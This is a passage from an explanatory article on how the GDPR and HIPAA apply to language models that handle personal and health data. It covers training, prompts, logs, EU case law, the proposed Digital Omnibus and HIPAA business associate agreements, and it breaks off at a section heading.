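# How the GDPR and HIPAA apply to large language models that handle personal and health data

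## The two laws and the points at which a language model handles personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a United States statute of 1996. "HIPAA" also refers to the privacy, security and breach-notification rules that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued under the statute. Both laws are older than today's large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use to draft letters, search records and ask about their symptoms. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators designed both laws mainly for the direct handling of data: who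 collects a record, who may open it and who passes it on. A language model complicates this because the same information can end up in several places, including the model's parameters, where nobody can simply look it up.

### From training text to an answer

A language model predicts text. Its developer trains it on a large collection of documents, often including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A loss function measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training program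 works out how much each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) contributed to the loss, shifts them slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next stretch. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) describes thousands or millions of such rounds. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, commissioned that report but does not present it as its official position.

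Only the parameters remain after training. One DeepSeek model on Barberá's list has 67 billion of them, and its developers trained it on two trillion tokens. No single parameter corresponds to a document or a person. But the procedure that teaches the model grammar also rewards it for giving a high probability to a particular phone number after a particular name, if the training text contains the pair. This is how models memorise training text, storing it closely enough to reproduce it later.

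A newly trained model can continue text but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they repeat the training procedure on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers or a hospital's past discharge summaries. Some fine-tuning methods change only a small share of the parameters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Personal data in any of these examples can leave traces in the parameters, just as personal data in the original corpus can.

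A prompt is the text that a user or a program sends to the model in one request, including any attached documents. The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Unlike training, this process does not change the model's parameters, so the model can learn a patient's diagnosis from a doctor's prompt only if someone later adds the stored conversation to a training set.

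Organisations that want answers based on their own documents often use retrieval-augmented generation instead of fine-tuning a model. Software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Deleting a document from the store keeps it out of later searches, whereas a fine-tuned model has no separate file to delete for each document it was trained on.

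### Where personal data can sit

Taken together, these stages leave eight places where information about a person may be found:

- The training set. Web pages name people, and Barberá warns that developers may take in personal details or confidential documents without intending to. Clinical models learn from patient records, usually after someone has removed the obvious identifiers.
- The model parameters, to the extent that the model has memorised something.
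- The prompt, which often concerns people other than the one typing.
- The retrieval store, together with any cache of past searches. If an outside company runs the search, it receives the queries too.
- The provider's logs. A company that runs a model may keep prompts and answers to find errors or improve the service, and some of that material may go into a later training set.
- The output. It can repeat personal data from the prompt or from the training set, and it can also contain false statements about a real person.
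- Stored memory, a feature that carries a user's preferences and past conversations from one session to the next.
- User feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a written correction, which a provider may store with the exchange it refers to.

Who handles the data at each of these points depends on how an organisation obtains its model. With a hosted service, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the organisation sends every prompt there through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. An organisation can instead download a model whose developer has published the parameters and run it on its own servers. The prompts and logs then stay in-house, although Barberá points out that the organisation often knows little about what was in the original training set. An organisation that builds a model from scratch handles the data at every point, but few hospitals have the computing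 power and expertise to do this.

Agents, systems that let a model use other software to complete a task, add more recipients of personal data. In Barberá's example, an agent asked to book a flight and a hotel passes the traveller's dates and preferences to two outside booking systems. An agent in a clinic might similarly contact an insurer's portal and an appointment calendar, and each of those systems may keep its own records.

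### Whom and what each law covers

Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person can be identifiable by a name, a hospital number, or a set of characteristics that together single them out. The same article defines processing broadly enough to cover practically anything done with data, from collection and storage to transmission and erasure. An organisation that handles personal data by computer therefore falls under the GDPR unless an exception applies, whether it is a bakery with a customer list or an AI company. The exceptions include criminal justice work by the competent authorities, activities outside the scope of EU law, and purely personal or household activity. The household exception covers a man who asks a chatbot about his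 mother's dementia, but not the company that runs the chatbot.

The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU, wherever their servers are, and to organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. For example, it covers an American chatbot company that markets its service in France, with respect to its users there, but normally not an Ohio clinic that treats a French tourist in Ohio.

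Responsibility under the GDPR depends on whether a party is a controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. AI vendors do not always fit into one role. When a hospital buys a note-writing model from an outside company, Tonekaboni and colleagues treat the hospital as the controller and the vendor as a processor or joint controller.

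Health data belong to the special categories in Article 9, which the GDPR protects more strictly than, say, a postal address. If a hospital replaces a patient's name with a code and stores the key separately, the data are pseudonymised, and the GDPR generally still applies. Only anonymous data fall outside it, meaning data from which nobody can identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Tonekaboni and colleagues tie that test to the means available to the recipient, so coded data might be personal data for the hospital but not for a recipient without access to the key.

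Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data. *§ 160.103 Definitions*, in the eCFR, the online text of the federal regulation, lists three kinds of covered entity: health plans, health care clearinghouses (companies that convert billing data between formats), and health care providers that transmit health information electronically in connection with standard transactions such as insurance claims. A therapist who takes only cash and never sends an electronic claim can therefore be outside HIPAA. A company that handles protected health information (PHI) on behalf of a covered entity is a business associate, and so is a subcontractor that handles it for a business associate. If a clinic buys dictation software whose maker sends the text to a model company, both companies can be business associates. HHS requires a written contract, called a business associate agreement, between the clinic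 and its associate. An organisation that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate does not have to comply with HIPAA.

PHI is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care. It excludes some education records, the employment records that a covered entity holds as an employer, and records of people who died more than 50 years ago. The GDPR, by contrast, covers only living people and leaves data about the dead to national law. HIPAA also makes fewer distinctions than the GDPR between more and less sensitive data. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), the rule treats a genetic test much like any other PHI, and gives special protection mainly to psychotherapy notes. De-identified data fall outside the rule. An organisation can de-identify data by removing 18 listed identifiers, provided it does not know that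 the remaining information could still identify someone, or by having an expert document that the risk of identification is very small.

When HHS wrote the original rule, some commenters pointed to other organisations that use health information. The law firm Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces HHS's reply that Congress had given it authority over only the three kinds of covered entity. The HITECH Act of 2009 later extended the duties to business associates, but the rule still applies only to certain kinds of organisation. The Congressional Research Service notes that when a covered entity makes a permitted disclosure to an organisation outside HIPAA, the rule no longer protects the information there.

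A patient's discharge letter in an Ohio clinic's files is protected health information (PHI) under HIPAA, and it remains PHI when a model company handles it under contract for the clinic. If the patient pastes the same letter into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA usually does not apply to the chatbot company's copy. In France, the GDPR covers the hospital, its contractor and the chatbot company.

| | GDPR | HIPAA rules |
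|---|---|---|
| Information | Any information about an identifiable living person | Identifiable health information that a covered entity or business associate holds |
| Who must comply | Nearly every organisation that handles such information | Health plans, clearinghouses, providers that bill electronically, and their business associates |
| Regulator | National data protection authorities (in France, the CNIL) | HHS's Office for Civil Rights; the Justice Department for crimes |
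| Main duties | Have a legal basis; limit purpose and quantity; inform people; keep data secure; respect rights such as access and erasure | Use and disclose PHI only as the rules or the patient allow; sign business associate agreements; apply safeguards; give patients access |
| Highest administrative penalty | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | $2,190,294 a year for violations of the same provision |

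Article 83 of the GDPR sets a higher ceiling on fines for breaches of the basic principles, the rules on special category data and people's rights. At 4% of turnover, that ceiling is €400 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. For failures in duties such as security and record-keeping, the ceiling is €10 million or 2% of turnover. Member states decide whether regulators may fine public bodies, such as public hospitals.

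HIPAA penalties rise with fault. Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026), a benefits consultancy's summary, puts the minimum at $145 for a violation that the organisation could not reasonably have known about, and at $73,011 for wilful neglect that it failed to correct within 30 days. The yearly cap of about $2.19 million applies to each provision separately, so an organisation that breaks several can owe more. In 2019 HHS said it would use lower yearly caps for most violations, starting at $25,000 before inflation for those committed unknowingly, but Mercer says the 2026 figures leave the status of that policy unclear. The penalty amounts Mercer lists probably still stand, since the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* called off the next round of increases.

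The GDPR's text may change soon. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed a position on amending the EU's data rules. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, adds standards for pseudonymisation and is meant to make AI training easier. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

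### A discharge letter in Lyon and in Ohio

Suppose a 68-year-old woman goes home after six days in the cardiology ward of a hospital in Lyon. Her three-page discharge letter gives her name, date of birth and hospital number, a diagnosis of heart failure, nine medicines, a note about her drinking, and the phone number of the daughter who will pick up her prescriptions. The ward doctor wants a half-page summary for the family physician. A clinic in Ohio, which bills insurers electronically, has just received a similar letter about one of its own patients and wants a summary for the chart. Both use a language model that an American company hosts.

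1. The doctor presses a button, and the record system copies the letter. The original stays in the patient's file.
2. The software builds a prompt from an instruction ("summarise this letter for a family physician") and the full text. It may also search the patient's file and add earlier notes.
3. The prompt travels over an encrypted connection to the provider's API. If the hospital bought the summary tool from a software vendor, the text may pass through the vendor's servers first.
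4. The provider's machines convert the letter into tokens, and the model writes the summary one token at a time.
5. The provider may copy the prompt and the summary to a log. How long the copy lasts depends on the contract and the settings of the account.
6. The summary returns to the record system, where the doctor checks it, corrects it and files it.
7. If the doctor marks the summary as wrong because it misstates a dose, the tool may send the rating back to the provider together with the whole exchange.

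By the end, copies of the letter may exist in the patient's file, a vendor's cache, the provider's log and a feedback record, and the summary may contain parts of it. The daughter's phone number has gone everywhere the full prompt went, although a physician hardly needs it in a summary. The letter takes the same route in Lyon and in Ohio. If either institution ran a downloaded model on its own servers, steps 3 to 5 would take place on site, and the institution could keep or delete any log itself.

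### What different evidence can settle

The two laws define their terms and set out duties, but they do not specify whether a file of model parameters contains anyone's data, a question their drafters had little reason to consider. Regulators and courts rule on such questions, though each decision concerns one company's facts and a higher court may overturn it. An experiment can prove that a particular model outputs a particular text under a particular method. If the method finds nothing, a better one might still succeed. Apparent leaks also need checking because, as Tonekaboni and colleagues point out, language models sometimes produce nearly word-for-word copies of text that was never in their training set. Contracts and technical documentation are good evidence of what a provider has promised to do with prompts, but weaker evidence of what happens on its servers. Surveys can estimate how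 many clinicians paste patient details into chatbots if the respondents are typical and candid. Breach reports count only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

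## What the GDPR requires when a language model is trained or used

The GDPR has no chapter on AI, so its general rules apply. A company that copies web pages to train a model is processing personal data, and so is a hospital that sends a discharge letter to one. Both must follow the principles in Article 5 and have a legal basis under Article 6. For health data they also need one of the exceptions in Article 9. The fullest guidance on applying Articles 5 and 6 to models is the European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB adopted it at the request of the Irish regulator, which had pointed out that the national authorities had no common position. The opinion guides those authorities, but courts can decide otherwise.

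### The principles of Article 5 and bulk text

Purpose limitation means that a controller must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not reuse them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. This is hard to apply to general-purpose models, which developers sell without listing every use in advance. The EDPB expects a developer to describe the type of model, its expected functions and what the developer already knows about deployment, such as whether it will sell the model or keep it in-house, but does not require a complete list of uses. A purpose such as "developing a French-language chat model for sale to businesses" would give a regulator something to check the data against, while "improving AI" would probably be too vague.

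Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, a developer that scrapes the web starts a new collection with its own purpose, while a hospital that fine-tunes a model on records it collected for treatment is reusing them. Unless the hospital has the patients' consent or a specific law to rely on, it must assess under Article 6(4) whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, taking account of the link between them, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for patients and the safeguards. Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards.

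Data minimisation limits the personal data processed to what the purpose requires. Training a language model takes an enormous amount of text but rarely requires a particular person's phone number. The EDPB therefore suggests replacing names and email addresses in the training set with invented ones, and cites language models as a case where this makes sense. But users expect a chatbot to know facts about public figures, such as who the president of France is. A filter has to separate public figures from private people across billions of pages, and it will remove some public figures and leave in some private people.

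The GDPR's accuracy principle requires a controller to take every reasonable step to correct or erase personal data that are inaccurate for the purpose of the processing. Suppose a local newspaper reports in 2012 that police suspect a named nurse of stealing drugs, twenty websites copy the story, and one short item in 2014 reports that the prosecutor dropped the case. Each page may have been accurate when it appeared. If a model is trained on all of them, its training data contain the accusation far more often than the news that the case was dropped, and the model may repeat the accusation. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in 2024 that warning users about unreliable answers is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle.

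The GDPR's storage limitation principle forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form longer than necessary. A developer can set a deletion date for its training files, though it has reasons to keep them, such as training the next version or answering complaints. It also has to document what it used, and the EDPB wants the documentation to include the web addresses of the sources. Deleting the files does not remove anything the model has memorised.

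Article 14 also requires a controller to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else. A developer that scrapes the web cannot contact everyone whose data it collects. An exception applies when informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB says scrapers may rely on it only if they fully meet its conditions.

### Legitimate interest in three steps

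Article 6 lists six legal bases: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. A developer cannot ask everyone who appears on the web for consent, and it has no contract with most of them. That usually leaves Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned override it. The EDPB divides this test into interest, necessity and balancing, and expects a controller to document all three.

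Most developers should be able to show a legitimate interest, which must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of developing a chatbot that assists users.

Necessity is harder to establish. The processing must serve the interest, and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. If a developer could reach its goal with a model trained without personal data, using personal data is not necessary. Much depends on how well the alternative must work. The EDPB refers to alternatives that would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". In a footnote, it quotes Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the EU Court of Justice, who argued in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign residents that an alternative need only perform adequately, even if the existing system is more effective. If dropping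 every patient forum from its corpus made a developer's model slightly worse at answering medical questions, then under the EDPB's wording the developer could argue for keeping the forums, but under the Advocate General's it probably could not.

The balancing test weighs the controller's interest against the effect on the people in the data. The EDPB lets authorities consider benefits, such as better access to health care, as well as harms. The factors weighed against the controller's interest are the nature of the data, the number of people affected, whether they include children, and what could happen to them if the model reveals something about them. Large-scale, indiscriminate scraping counts against a developer that has few safeguards.

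People's reasonable expectations matter a great deal in this assessment. For a woman who described her hepatitis on a forum under her own name in 2014 and has since forgotten the post, the Board's factors include whether the page was public, what privacy settings the site offered, whether she has any relationship with the developer, and whether she knows the text is still online. A sentence about AI training in a privacy policy does not settle what she could reasonably expect. The Board also cites the Court's 2023 judgment in the case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), in which the judges accepted that product improvement might be a legitimate interest but doubted that it could override users' rights, given the scale of Meta's processing and the fact that users could not reasonably expect it.

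A developer that would lose the balancing test can add safeguards. Only those that go beyond its existing legal duties count. The EDPB gives these examples, among others:

- Leave some time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can object.
- Offer an opt-out without conditions. Article 21 only gives people a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller may refuse if it has compelling reasons.
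- Erase data on request even where Article 17 would not require it.
- Skip websites that refuse scrapers, for instance through a robots.txt file, and sites on especially sensitive subjects.
- Let people report that a model has reproduced their data, together with the prompt that caused it.
- Filter the model's outputs for personal data once it is in use.

The Board attaches no weights to these factors and sets no threshold, so two authorities could disagree about the same corpus.

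### Why health data need a second ground

Article 9 prohibits processing special category data, with ten exceptions. These include explicit consent, medical care under a duty of professional secrecy, research based on EU or national law, and data that the person has manifestly made public. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in December 2023, in case C-667/21, that a controller handling health data for medical purposes needs an Article 6 basis as well as an Article 9 exception.

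The Court also reads the special categories broadly. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing the name was processing special category data, because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. In case C-21/23 (October 2024), a German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon and a competitor sued. The Court held that the customers' names, addresses and order details were health data, even for medicines that need no prescription and though a customer might have been buying for someone else. By this standard, much ordinary web text is health data, such as a named person's review of a migraine tablet or a football club's thanks to a volunteer who is back from chemotherapy.

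Under the judgment in the Meta case, if a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the entire set as soon as it contains one sensitive item, unless an exception applies. The Court added that it does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was looking for it. If a web corpus contains ten million passages about the health of identifiable people and a filter catches 99% of them, 100,000 remain. Read literally, the judgment makes training on that corpus unlawful unless an exception covers every remaining passage. The exception for data that people have made public about themselves can cover a patient's own blog if the patient deliberately opened it to everyone, but it does not cover what a neighbour wrote about the patient.

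Developers can point to the Court's 2019 ruling on search engines in case C-136/17, in which four people wanted Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them. The Court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google had to examine a link when the person concerned asked, but did not have to check every page in advance. If the same reasoning covered model developers, they could train on web text that contains stray health data and deal with requests afterwards.

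The comparison between AI developers and search engines has some merit. Both automatically copy pages that other people published, and neither is looking for a particular person's diagnosis. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne accepted the argument in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta's AI training in urgent proceedings. But a search engine can remove a link within minutes and leave the page where it is. A developer chooses its sources and can filter them before training, and it has no link to remove afterwards. The leeway makes most sense where a controller can act effectively on a later request, so it fits a chatbot's web search much better than the model's parameters. None of the EU Court judgments described here concerned a language model.

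### The hospital in Lyon

The Lyon hospital from the earlier example can justify its processing more easily than the developer can, because it uses the discharge letter to treat the patient described in it. A public hospital relies on its public task under Article 6, since public authorities may not use legitimate interest for their official tasks. Under Article 9, it can use the exception for medical care if someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for the processing. Minimisation still applies, so the software should remove the daughter's phone number before sending the prompt. It can leave in the note about the patient's drinking, which is relevant to the family physician's treatment of heart failure.

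If the hospital also wants to fine-tune a model on ten years of discharge letters, that processing is no longer part of treating this patient. The hospital would probably have to classify the project as research, and French law would then require it to follow a standard research methodology published by the CNIL, the French data protection authority, or obtain an individual authorisation.

Under Article 28, the hospital may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it needs a written contract with each. The contract must limit the provider to the hospital's documented instructions, bind its staff to confidentiality, require it to delete or return the data when the service ends, and let the hospital carry out audits. The provider needs the hospital's written authorisation to bring in another company, and must impose the same duties on that company. A note-writing tool can easily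 involve a software vendor, a model company and a cloud host, so the hospital has to know every company in the chain. If the model company goes beyond its instructions and trains its own models on the letters, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that training. It then needs its own legal basis and Article 9 exception, and cannot rely on patient care for either.

A hospital that deploys a model containing personal data should also check the source of the training data and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough when the use is riskier. According to the EDPB, a regulator that finds a model's training unlawful can impose a fine, order the developer to erase part or all of the dataset or, if that is proportionate, order it to delete the model. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires a self-declaration that covers compliance with data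 protection law, but the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive. If the model is anonymous in the GDPR's sense, unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful. Regulators and courts decide whether a model can be anonymous.

Article 32 requires security that matches the risk, and it mentions encryption, pseudonymisation and regular testing. For a hospital that puts patient data in a prompt, this means encrypting the connection, restricting access to logs, and perhaps replacing the patient's name with a code before sending the text, so that a leak does less harm.

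Article 33 requires a controller to report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the model company discovers on Monday morning that a stranger could read its logs, and tells the hospital on Tuesday at 3 p.m., the hospital's deadline is normally Friday at 3 p.m. The company must inform the hospital without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no fixed deadline for this, so hospitals often have reason to put one in the contract. If the risk to patients is high, the hospital must tell them too.

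Before it starts, the hospital will almost certainly need an impact assessment under Article 35, which is compulsory for large-scale processing of health data. A single family doctor who uses the same tool may not need one because, under the GDPR's preamble, processing the data of one physician's patients does not count as large-scale. In the assessment, the hospital describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures against them. If the remaining risk is high, the hospital must consult the CNIL before going ahead.

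Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A summary that a doctor reads and corrects is not such a decision. Using a tool to sort referrals into urgent and routine could be one if nobody reviews the results. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be the decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply if a doctor signs everything the tool proposes. If the decision relies on health data, Article 22 requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest, as well as safeguards for the patient.

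### The European Health Data Space

A company that wants to train a clinical model on hospital records currently must follow national rules and negotiate with each hospital. The European Health Data Space regulation (Regulation 2025/327) will create a common route to these records. It entered into force in March 2025, but most of its rules on reusing health records apply only from 26 March 2029. Access to some kinds of data, including genetic and clinical trial data, begins on 26 March 2031.

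Each member state will have a health data access body. Companies and universities will apply to it for a data permit, and the body will then obtain the data from hospitals and other holders, which will be legally required to supply it. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms for health care. The prohibited uses include advertising and decisions that harm a person, such as raising an insurance premium. The body has three months to decide on a complete application and may take three more. It supplies anonymised data unless the applicant shows that the work requires pseudonymised records. Patients may opt out without giving a reason, although member states can make exceptions in the public interest.

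Applicants work with the data in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they may download only non-personal data. This rule is easy to apply to a table of averages. For a language model trained on pseudonymised discharge letters, the access body must decide whether the parameters still contain personal data, because if they do, the developer cannot download the model. Applicants must also show a legal basis under Article 6, which a permit does not replace.

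### The Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that postpones deadlines in the AI Act is already in force (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*), but the amendments to the GDPR are not.

The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not count as personal for a company merely because someone else could identify the person. Under a proposed Article 88c, companies could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, with safeguards including an unconditional right to object. The Commission also proposed an exception in Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in AI datasets although the developer tried to keep them out. The developer would have to remove such data when it found them or, if removal took disproportionate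 effort, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The exception would give model developers some of the leeway that search engines already have, but developers would have to filter in advance.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, disliked much of this at first. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the apparent removal of the new definition and of the planned changes to Article 22. A second draft, from April, also removed Article 88c. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported this as final, but it was later reversed. In June, Denmark objected in the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that it was hard to see any real simplification for AI without Article 88c. In September, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus*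 (2026) argued that a mention in the preamble would not give businesses certainty and that member states might interpret it differently. The same month, *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a protest by the European teachers' union federation ETUCE, described a leaked draft from the Irish presidency that brought the provision back as Article 88bis. The Council kept the provision in the position it approved in October (ST-14756-2026-INIT).

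| | GDPR in force | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council position, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Any information about an identifiable person | Narrower: depends on whether the holder can identify the person | Existing definition, with new rules on pseudonymisation |
| Legitimate interest for AI | Possible under Article 6(1)(f), case by case | Explicit in Article 88c | Explicit in Article 88bis |
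| Leftover sensitive data in AI datasets | Prohibited without an Article 9 exception | New exception | New exception with added safeguards |
| Breach reports | To the national authority | Through a single EU entry point | Through national entry points |

Data protection authorities supported the Council's position on the definition. White reports that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, had opposed the Commission's version, and that the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

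Article 88bis is more disputed. noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems's privacy group, calls it a digital expropriation. noyb believes it would automatically make almost any use of personal data in the context of AI lawful, even for people who have never used an AI product and for posts they wrote decades ago. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and the controller's general duties in Article 24, but noyb replies that both apply anyway.

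Other readings are milder. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes Article 6 as the continuing legal basis, and Cornelißen points out that AI companies already rely on legitimate interest, so the amendment would settle a legal dispute about existing practice. If Article 88bis only refers to Article 6(1)(f), a developer would still have to show necessity and pass the balancing test, and "automatically" goes too far. Still, a regulator would find it much harder to argue that indiscriminate scraping can never pass the test once the law names AI training as a legitimate interest.

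The Council argues that companies need simpler rules and that people will keep their protection. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) quotes the Irish foreign minister, Helen McEntee, making this argument and reports the extra safeguards for sensitive data. The technologist Robin Berjon doubts that the benefits would reach European companies. His *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* argues that the new legal bases for AI in the Commission's version would create uncertainty that large firms with legal departments can manage and small firms cannot. He also cites the Commission's own estimate that all its simplification packages together would save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, about 0.07% of EU GDP.

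noyb says that Germany supported the Council's text, but Rudl reports that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia, partly because Germany had wanted an impact assessment first.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). Rudl and Cornelißen expect a decision in February 2027. Negotiations can begin only after that decision, and any of the provisions could still change.

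## What HIPAA requires when a language model receives patient information

HIPAA's Privacy Rule lists the purposes for which a clinic may use or disclose PHI, and for most other purposes the clinic needs the patient's written authorisation. The clinic does not weigh interests or choose a legal basis, as a controller does under the GDPR. The list begins with disclosure to the patient, followed by treatment, payment and health care operations, according to the current text reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026). Dhiman (2026) points out in *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* that HIPAA does not deal directly with model training, prompt logs or the databases behind retrieval. A clinic that wants to use a model therefore has to work out which purpose each prompt serves and who may receive the text for that purpose.

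### Treatment, payment and health care operations

The eCFR's *Definitions* for the Privacy Rule describe treatment as providing, coordinating or managing health care, including consultations and referrals between providers. The Ohio clinic uses a discharge letter for treatment when it has a model summarise the letter for the chart. Payment covers claims, eligibility checks and reviews of medical necessity, so the clinic may also have the model draft an appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for a heart scan. Health care operations include quality reviews, staff training, audits and business planning, which could allow the clinic to have a model check a year of discharge letters for missing dose instructions.

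None of these uses requires the patient's authorisation. Marketing usually does, and so does selling PHI. Most uses and disclosures of psychotherapy notes also require it, but the term covers only notes that a mental health professional keeps separate from the rest of the record. If an AI tool transcribes a counselling session and files the transcript in the ordinary chart, the transcript does not get that extra protection.

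### When a model provider becomes a business associate

Under the eCFR definition, a company is a business associate if it creates, receives, maintains or transmits PHI on a covered entity's behalf for a regulated function, such as data analysis or processing. The company that hosts the Ohio clinic's model receives the letter to summarise it, so it is a business associate even if nobody has signed a contract. Without a contract, the clinic has broken the rules by sending the letter.

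HHS considers a cloud company a business associate even if it stores only encrypted electronic PHI (ePHI) and has no key to read it, because the company still receives and maintains the information. Encryption protects confidentiality, but it does not stop malware from corrupting a file or make records available during an emergency. The company also has to secure its buildings and the administrative tools that run its servers. If only the customer controls who can view the data, HHS lets the customer handle user authentication for both parties and advises them to put this division of work in writing.

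A language model service has more access than that cloud company, because an ordinary model computes on readable tokens and the provider's machines must decrypt the prompt before the model can answer it. Some providers offer zero data retention, which means they do not keep prompts and outputs after answering, subject to stated exceptions. HHS exempts mere carriers, such as telephone companies, but only for PHI that they hold transiently, according to *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016), a post on the law blog Password Protected. A provider with zero data retention is still not a mere carrier, because it uses the prompt to write a new text instead of delivering it to someone else. Password Protected also cites a $2.7 million settlement with a covered entity that had stored ePHI on a cloud server without a proper agreement.

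If the clinic runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer never receives PHI and is not a business associate. If the clinic rents the computers from a cloud company, that company is a business associate. So is a contractor who can read patient data while maintaining the system.

### What the business associate agreement must contain

Before PHI goes to a business associate, the covered entity needs "satisfactory assurance", in the words of the regulation that Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces, that the company will safeguard it. The assurance takes the form of a business associate agreement (BAA). The BAA must set out the permitted uses of the PHI, let the covered entity end the contract if the company violates a material term, and oblige the company to:

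- use and disclose PHI only as the agreement or the law allows;
- apply appropriate safeguards and comply with the Security Rule;
- report breaches, security incidents and any use the agreement does not allow;
- hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions;
- make PHI available so that patients can see it, ask for corrections and obtain a list of certain disclosures;
- open its relevant practices and records to HHS;
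- return or destroy the PHI when the contract ends, if that is feasible.

HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* offers sample wording, but the parties have to adapt it to a language model service themselves. For example, the Security Rule counts unsuccessful attempts at access as security incidents. A model company that reported each one would message the clinic about every failed log-in, so agreements commonly cover them with a single standing notice.

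The Ohio clinic bought its summary tool from a software vendor. The vendor sends the text to a model company, which rents servers from a cloud host. The clinic needs an agreement only with the vendor, the vendor needs one with the model company, and the model company needs one with the host. Under the GDPR, the hospital in Lyon must authorise each additional company, but HIPAA does not require the Ohio clinic to approve subcontractors or even know their names. The clinic can ask for a list of subcontractors in the contract.

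Patients have a right to see and correct what HIPAA calls the designated record set, which includes medical and billing records and any other records that the clinic uses to make decisions about them. A model's summary becomes part of the set once the clinic files it in the chart. A prompt log that engineers keep only to find errors is probably not part of it. But if the tool stores earlier conversations about a patient and uses them to generate its next suggestion, those stored conversations probably are, and the vendor must be able to supply them.

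### Minimum necessary

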